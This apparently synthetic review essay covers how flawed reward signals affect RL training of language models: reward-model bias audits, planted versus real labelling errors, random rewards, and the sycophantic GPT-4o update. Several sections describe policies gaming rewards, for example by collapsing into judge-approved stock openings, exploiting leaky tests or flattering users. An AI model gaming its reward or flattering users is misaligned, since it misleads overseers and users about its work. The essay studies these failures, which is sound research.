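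Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The table compares training on the two rewards. One unit of time corresponds to a gradient step of size 1, and the figures are approximate.

| Time | True reward: best response | Mediocre response | Average true reward | Faulty reward: best response | Mediocre response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | −0.62 | 1% | 20% | −0.62 |
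| 30 | 0.03% | 98% | 0.76 | 2.6% | 17% | −0.64 |
| 60 | 0.02% | 99% | 0.78 | 92% | 1% | 0.85 |

The policy trained on the true reward improves quickly and then stalls just below 0.8. The policy trained on the faulty reward appears to be failing at time 30 but has overtaken the other by time 60. The error therefore helps only if training lasts long enough and the policy can reach the best response.

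Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If *p* is the initial probability of the best response, training on the faulty reward gets close to the best possible reward in time at most proportional to 1/*p*. Training on the true reward takes at least time proportional to 1/*p*^(14/13), which grows faster as *p* shrinks. The proof assumes that the responses share no features. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to write it can also make the best one more likely, and the policy need not stall. If the two responses' features point in opposite directions, the delay gets worse, and the policy may never reach the best response.

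The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while under the stricter reward it learned both. When both constraints were about equally easy, either reward usually worked. But in some cases with one easy constraint, the policy learned both with partial credit and failed to with the stricter reward. A policy that never meets both constraints gets no signal from the stricter reward.

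### Accuracy that accounts for harm

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new accuracy measure. Ordinary accuracy counts a comparison as correct if the preferred response scores higher than all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if all the dispreferred responses score below the average reward of the policy's own responses, because training would make those responses less likely anyway. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as a mistake if the policy's average is 2.5 but not if it is 4, so the same reward model can get different results for different policies. A weighted version counts comparisons more heavily when they are between responses the policy is likely to write.

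They tested the measures by training four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with RLOO. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave a gain closer to the largest available than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Weighting by probability did not consistently help. The results were similar with another dataset, another true reward and a GPT model as the judge.

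Even so, every rank correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Even at 0.4, the improved measure would account for only about 16% of the variation in how the reward models rank.

Harm-aware accuracy also counts some harmful errors as correct. This happens when an excellent preferred response scores lower than a dispreferred response that is itself below the average, even though training would push the policy away from the excellent response. Shang and colleagues exclude the best response from their benign category for this reason, but a preference dataset doesn't identify which responses are that good. The weak correlations may also arise because none of these measures accounts for reward variance, which affects training speed separately from accuracy.

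### Auditing for particular biases

A direct audit alters one property of a response or prompt and measures how the score changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models this way. Four are recent models that do well on RewardBench 2, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

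The length test used school mathematics problems because their answers can be padded without changing the result. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

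A test for overconfidence put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how much less often the reward model scored them above a wrong answer. A test for sycophancy took questions that the reward model could answer correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the reward model then favoured agreeing with the user.

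| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points) | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

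The older model had the familiar bias towards longer answers. It could not distinguish right from wrong answers of equal length, but it usually scored the right answer higher once that answer was padded. The four recent models had the opposite bias, and the AllenAI model was hardly better than guessing when the correct answer was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but not if it makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. A language model padded the answers, so it may also have added new mistakes to some of them.

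The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions A and D, the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and 17 for the recent models, depending on the dataset. When they listed the options in a sentence instead, the recent models were usually more accurate if the correct answer came first, while DeBERTa was more accurate if it came last.

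Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models favor the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues conclude that the rewards depend on style, but this is the weakest part of the audit because it did not hold quality constant, so responses typical of that model may simply have been better. If the effect is real, it could partly explain why a reward model's lineage matters in PPO.

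### Correcting a bias with a probe

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its activations, and calculates the score from the last layer of them. The researchers averaged these activations over padded answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They call this direction a probe. Subtracting the part of each response's activations that lies along the probe removes it from the score:

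corrected activations = activations − (activations · probe) × probe

On the mathematics problems, the length probe raised the AllenAI model's accuracy with padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. A similar probe for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy to below two points for every model. The length probe lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a significant loss because it is within five points. That margin is generous, since it equals the gap between the five best models on the leaderboard.

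Sycophancy was harder to remove. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise get wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that represents agreement apparently also carries information about which answer is right.

The length correction had mixed effects on other data. The table gives the correlation between reward and length, first across all RewardBench 2 responses and then among 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from responses to other prompts in the dataset.

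| Reward model | RewardBench 2: before | After | Same AlpacaEval prompt: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | −0.061 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | 0.134 | 0.087 |

On RewardBench 2, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model. The AllenAI model had penalised length on the mathematics problems, so the correction raised the scores of long responses. But on RewardBench 2, the model already scored longer responses higher. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as intended, because it repairs an excessive penalty. A developer who wanted to stop a chat model from growing wordier could equally see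 it as harmful. The correlation doesn't show which view is right, because it covers different prompts and doesn't separate length from quality.

Correlations among responses to the same prompt are more relevant to training, since the policy learns by comparing such responses. On the AlpacaEval responses, a published method that adjusts for length across all prompts reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The probes reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04.

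Correcting the recent reward models brought little practical benefit. In best-of-64 on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with each of the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, responses chosen with the corrected AllenAI model won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons against those chosen with the original. Fein and colleagues did not train any policies with the corrected rewards.

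### What to check before training

**The spread of scores on the policy's own responses** is the best-supported measure to check before training. A developer can sample several responses to each training prompt, score them with each candidate reward model on a common scale and compare the variance within prompts. Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training, and in their experiments variance predicted the early gain better than accuracy did. A strong bias also spreads the scores, so the developer needs to measure accuracy on the same responses too. Malik and colleagues' results on lineage are another reason to use responses from the actual policy instead of a public test set.

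Comparing a reward model's scores for responses of similar quality but different lengths reliably detects a length bias, provided that the responses answer the same prompt and the prompts cover the kinds of task used in training. The AllenAI model's results on mathematics would have been a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A larger bias can reasonably be expected to cause more growth in length, but the evidence is thin. Across Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, length accounted for more of the PPO gains when the reward model's scores correlated more strongly with length. However, three reward models are too few to establish a rule, and one of the policies was already close to its length limit. The same kind of test can detect biases towards confidence, agreement or formatting, but what the policy will learn from them is just as uncertain.

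**Ties near the ceiling** are worth checking in two ways. Excellent responses should score higher than merely good ones, which is a check for saturation. Equally good responses should get nearly equal scores, which matters because GRPO can turn a tiny, arbitrary preference between two good answers into a large advantage. Both checks are mathematically reasonable, but there is little evidence that they predict training results. The Ties scores in RewardBench 2 had a relatively low correlation with best-of-N results, and Malik and colleagues did not test them separately against PPO.

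The most direct check is a short optimisation run, scored by people or by a judge that had no part in the reward. Fang and colleagues' results support using the intended training algorithm for this run, since best-of-N did not reveal which reward models would fail. A short run can expose a bias that spreads quickly, but it would have missed the late and damaging self-praise bias in CHERRL. It can also favour the wrong reward model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some less accurate reward models were ahead at first but fell behind later. In the worked case above, stopping at time 30 would have meant rejecting the reward that gave the better policy at time 60.

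## Do results from planted errors hold for real reward signals?

A trial run with a real reward model can show that a policy got worse, but it seldom shows which of the reward model's flaws was responsible. Researchers get around this by planting errors in a reward they trust. They add one distortion of known size and keep the original reward to measure the damage. If two sets of runs differ only in the distortion, any consistent difference in the results must come from it.

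Real flaws are harder to isolate than planted ones. Fein and colleagues' audit showed that one reward model can have several. The feature that a flawed reward favors can also correlate with real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes a better one. Many flaws depend on the prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses that it rejected also fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. An error rate measured before training may therefore not hold once the policy improves.

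### Failures that nobody planted

Some real failures closely resemble planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report a collapse like the one Egashira and colleagues caused by rewarding "python". A real judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, only five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Whether a policy finds a real flaw can therefore depend on chance.

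Real false negatives also affect training much as planted ones do, though the damage can last longer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker that rejected correct answers slowed early learning, and the policy's final score was 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers repaired the rejections. Policies adapt to such checkers, much as Egashira and colleagues' Qwen policy switched to Chinese. For example, they add the answer box that one popular checker looks for.

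These cases show that the failures caused by planted errors can also occur with real reward signals. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to write about a reward that failed than one that worked.

### Wrong labels that were partly right

A planted error is only useful if the researcher knows which rewards are wrong, and some influential tests did not meet this condition. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose stored answers they had replaced with answers from the model that had been marked wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ended within 5 points of the accuracy from a run with correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the replacement answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several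 valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different notation.

Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, a program and a GPT-5 judge compared each label with the list, and the researchers inspected samples of the judge's decisions. This removed 16.4% of the labels. If only 16.4% had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right labels only about one time in a hundred, so some right labels may remain in the cleaned dataset. Any that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

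After training on the cleaned set, the same model scored lower than the run with correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. As in the random-flip experiments, small amounts of noise did little harm, but correct labels clearly mattered.

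Unlike random flips, which favour no particular wrong answer, these labels reward answers that the model already tends to give. The policy matched them easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. It beat the untrained model only when each had a single attempt per problem. With more attempts, it solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems. At 50% wrong labels, a correction designed for random errors did not close the gap to training on clean labels, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. Dr. GRPO and three other variants of the algorithm did not close the gap either.

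Zhu and Kang also tested errors that human annotators had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries (Text2SQL), and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction and another checked it. The researchers then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters separately on the original and corrected examples, and tested them on a set whose labels a different group had corrected. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples.

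This is strong evidence that real labelling errors do harm, from much larger models than most planted-error studies use, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A wrong query can reward wrong responses, but it can also match no response, which leaves GRPO with no signal about correctness. Correcting the label might therefore help mainly by making the question usable again rather than by removing a misleading reward, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

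### A test suite that accepts wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether real false positives do similar damage. MBPP's original tests, about three per programming problem, let many wrong programs pass. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the added ones as the reward. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version with five random seeds.

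Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main measures and the number of runs before seeing the results. Zhang also decided in advance to treat the original tests as harmless if they lowered scores by less than 1.5 points on 292 held-out problems, all scored with the added tests.

The policy trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this barely affected performance on new problems. But the 1.5-point margin is wide, because training improved held-out scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a second set. A loss of 0.75 points would cancel about a third of that improvement.

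The policy also did not learn to produce more false positives. They made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early and late in training, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. On the problem with the largest persistent source of false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed from one another.

The lack of a common pattern probably explains why this reward did less harm than the near-miss verifier in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task. In that task, approximate answers earned reward on every problem. MBPP's gaps differ from problem to problem, so a policy cannot exploit them all with one strategy.

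A check that took little compute showed before training where false positives would be common. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the added ones. On the 77 problems flagged this way, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

The study also shows how uncertain the true reward can be outside a planted test. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the added tests and judged only 47.6% of them to be actually wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Under earlier versions of the classification rules, the share was 68.8% and then 59.9%. The held-out scores rely on the same kind of test, so they probably contain similar mistakes.

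The preprint is by one person, but Zhang registered replications with two other small models before collecting their data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards. The average effect stayed within the margin for both models, although the Llama model's results on MBPP alone were too imprecise to show this. In longer runs of 800 steps, false positives again did not become more common, but only one of the two models tested had enough data to detect a modest rise if there had been one.

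The main result depends on mechanical test scores rather than personal judgement, and Zhang says the code and logs are public. But language models ran the experiments, drafted the text and carried out the internal reviews, while one person directed them and made all the rulings on individual programs. No independent group has repeated the work yet. The result is reasonable evidence that this test suite does little harm to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a few hundred steps, but not that weak tests are safe in general.

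### Why the starting model matters

Shao and colleagues also trained models on random rewards. Such a reward has a J of 0, so it should not favour right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

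Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which restrains updates that change a token's probability by more than a set fraction. If that limit is 20%, a token already at 90% cannot rise far enough to be clipped, but it can be clipped when it falls below 72%. Random rewards can therefore make a common habit more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in computer code, and if this habit tends to produce right answers, accuracy will rise.

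Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures were 0.0% and 2.0%.

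Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly damaged it. They conclude that random rewards help the model recall stored answers, a hypothesis that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also adopts. The arithmetic result supports this, but long calculations differ from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

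Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from a low starting score. The Qwen model did much worse when the prompt used its official chat layout, and much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to the accuracy it had without that layout.

Other experiments suggest that the training problems may hardly matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that had an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it is not unique to Qwen. The instruction asked for reasoning and a final answer on its own line, so part of the gain may come from following that format.

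*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped updates with random rewards as mainly changing how varied a policy's outputs are, and reports training on data described as uncontaminated. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as unresolved. For now, improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that a policy can learn from a noisy reward, because the policy might have improved without any information about correctness. Runs with random or format-only rewards are a better baseline.

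The starting model also affects how much harm wrong labels do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, and replaced some of the correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most results stayed close to those from clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels. Llama models on these two subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse results when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

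This seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's result, but the two studies use different standards. A model can improve despite wrong labels and still end well below one trained on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also created their wrong labels in much the same way as those in a dataset where Zhu and Kang found that some supposedly wrong labels were correct. If 16.4% of Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels were also correct, their 70% noise rate would really be about 59%.

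Rahman and colleagues found that the models less tolerant of noise reached their maximum training reward sooner. When trained on only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came within 1% of its maximum after 302 steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after 55. The Llama model's reward curves were almost the same at every noise level, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. Llama's reasoning on mathematics also supported its correct answers less often, as scored by a judge model.

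To test whether earlier training causes this difference, the researchers continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% wrong labels. A model given the same fine-tuning without the extra pretraining did not improve meaningfully at that noise level. This is better evidence than a comparison between model families, which differ in many ways, but it covers only one small model and one subject.

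An error rate that does little harm to one policy may therefore badly damage another. A planted-error test on one model thus gives only limited evidence about a different model, even when the reward is identical.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

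The ratings were partly informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also included other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

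OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. Its user trials also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could have had the same bias as the new reward.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, because the behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI could compare it with the previous version. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause. Withdrawing the update reversed all its changes at once, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model with only the new reward removed. OpenAI knows its training process better than outsiders do, but its explanation, written a week after the release, says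 only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Two training runs would test this directly, one with the complete update except for the ratings and another with the ratings as the only change.

### What the existing tests cover

Most planted-error experiments use short tasks and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though Egashira and colleagues checked their main patterns at 32 billion. Zhu and Kang's BIRD experiments used models of up to 685 billion parameters, but trained only a small set of added parameters. Gupta and Joshi note that most of the tasks in their survey are mathematical. They found audits of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, but no studies of the effects of training on those verifiers.

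Researchers have planted random flips, wrong labels, near misses, rewarded words and judge biases, usually one at a time. Singhal and colleagues studied length, and Razin and colleagues studied range compression, but neither study varied both independently in the same experiment. The combination matters because a tiny length bonus can reverse GRPO's update when quality scores are capped, as the earlier worked example showed.

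### A more informative test

A better experiment would vary both distortions together. Researchers could use programming problems with trusted tests and take the share of tests passed as the true reward. They would train with every combination of three length bonuses (none, small and large) and three versions of the quality score (unchanged, halved and capped), adding the bonus after changing the score. If the distortions acted separately, the small bonus would do the same harm with every version of the score. According to the calculations for GRPO, it would do much more harm with the capped score. Repeating the runs with Dr. GRPO would show whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation is responsible.

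The GRPO part would take 90 runs with two model families and five seeds per combination. Zhang completed 42 runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, partly on consumer graphics cards, so the experiment is affordable at that scale. Repeated runs are essential because Deng and colleagues found that runs with identical settings differed greatly in when reward hacking occurred.

Researchers could also make the planted errors more like those of a real reward model. They could measure how the model's mistakes on the policy's own responses vary with response length, response quality and prompt type, then add the same pattern of errors to a trusted reward. They would need to repeat the measurement during training. If the policy changed in the same way under both rewards, the measured pattern would probably explain most of the real model's effect. Otherwise, the real model would have some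 other important flaw.

To make such results easier to interpret, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. They also recommend random and format-only rewards as baselines, more than one model family, and test problems published after the model's training data was collected.
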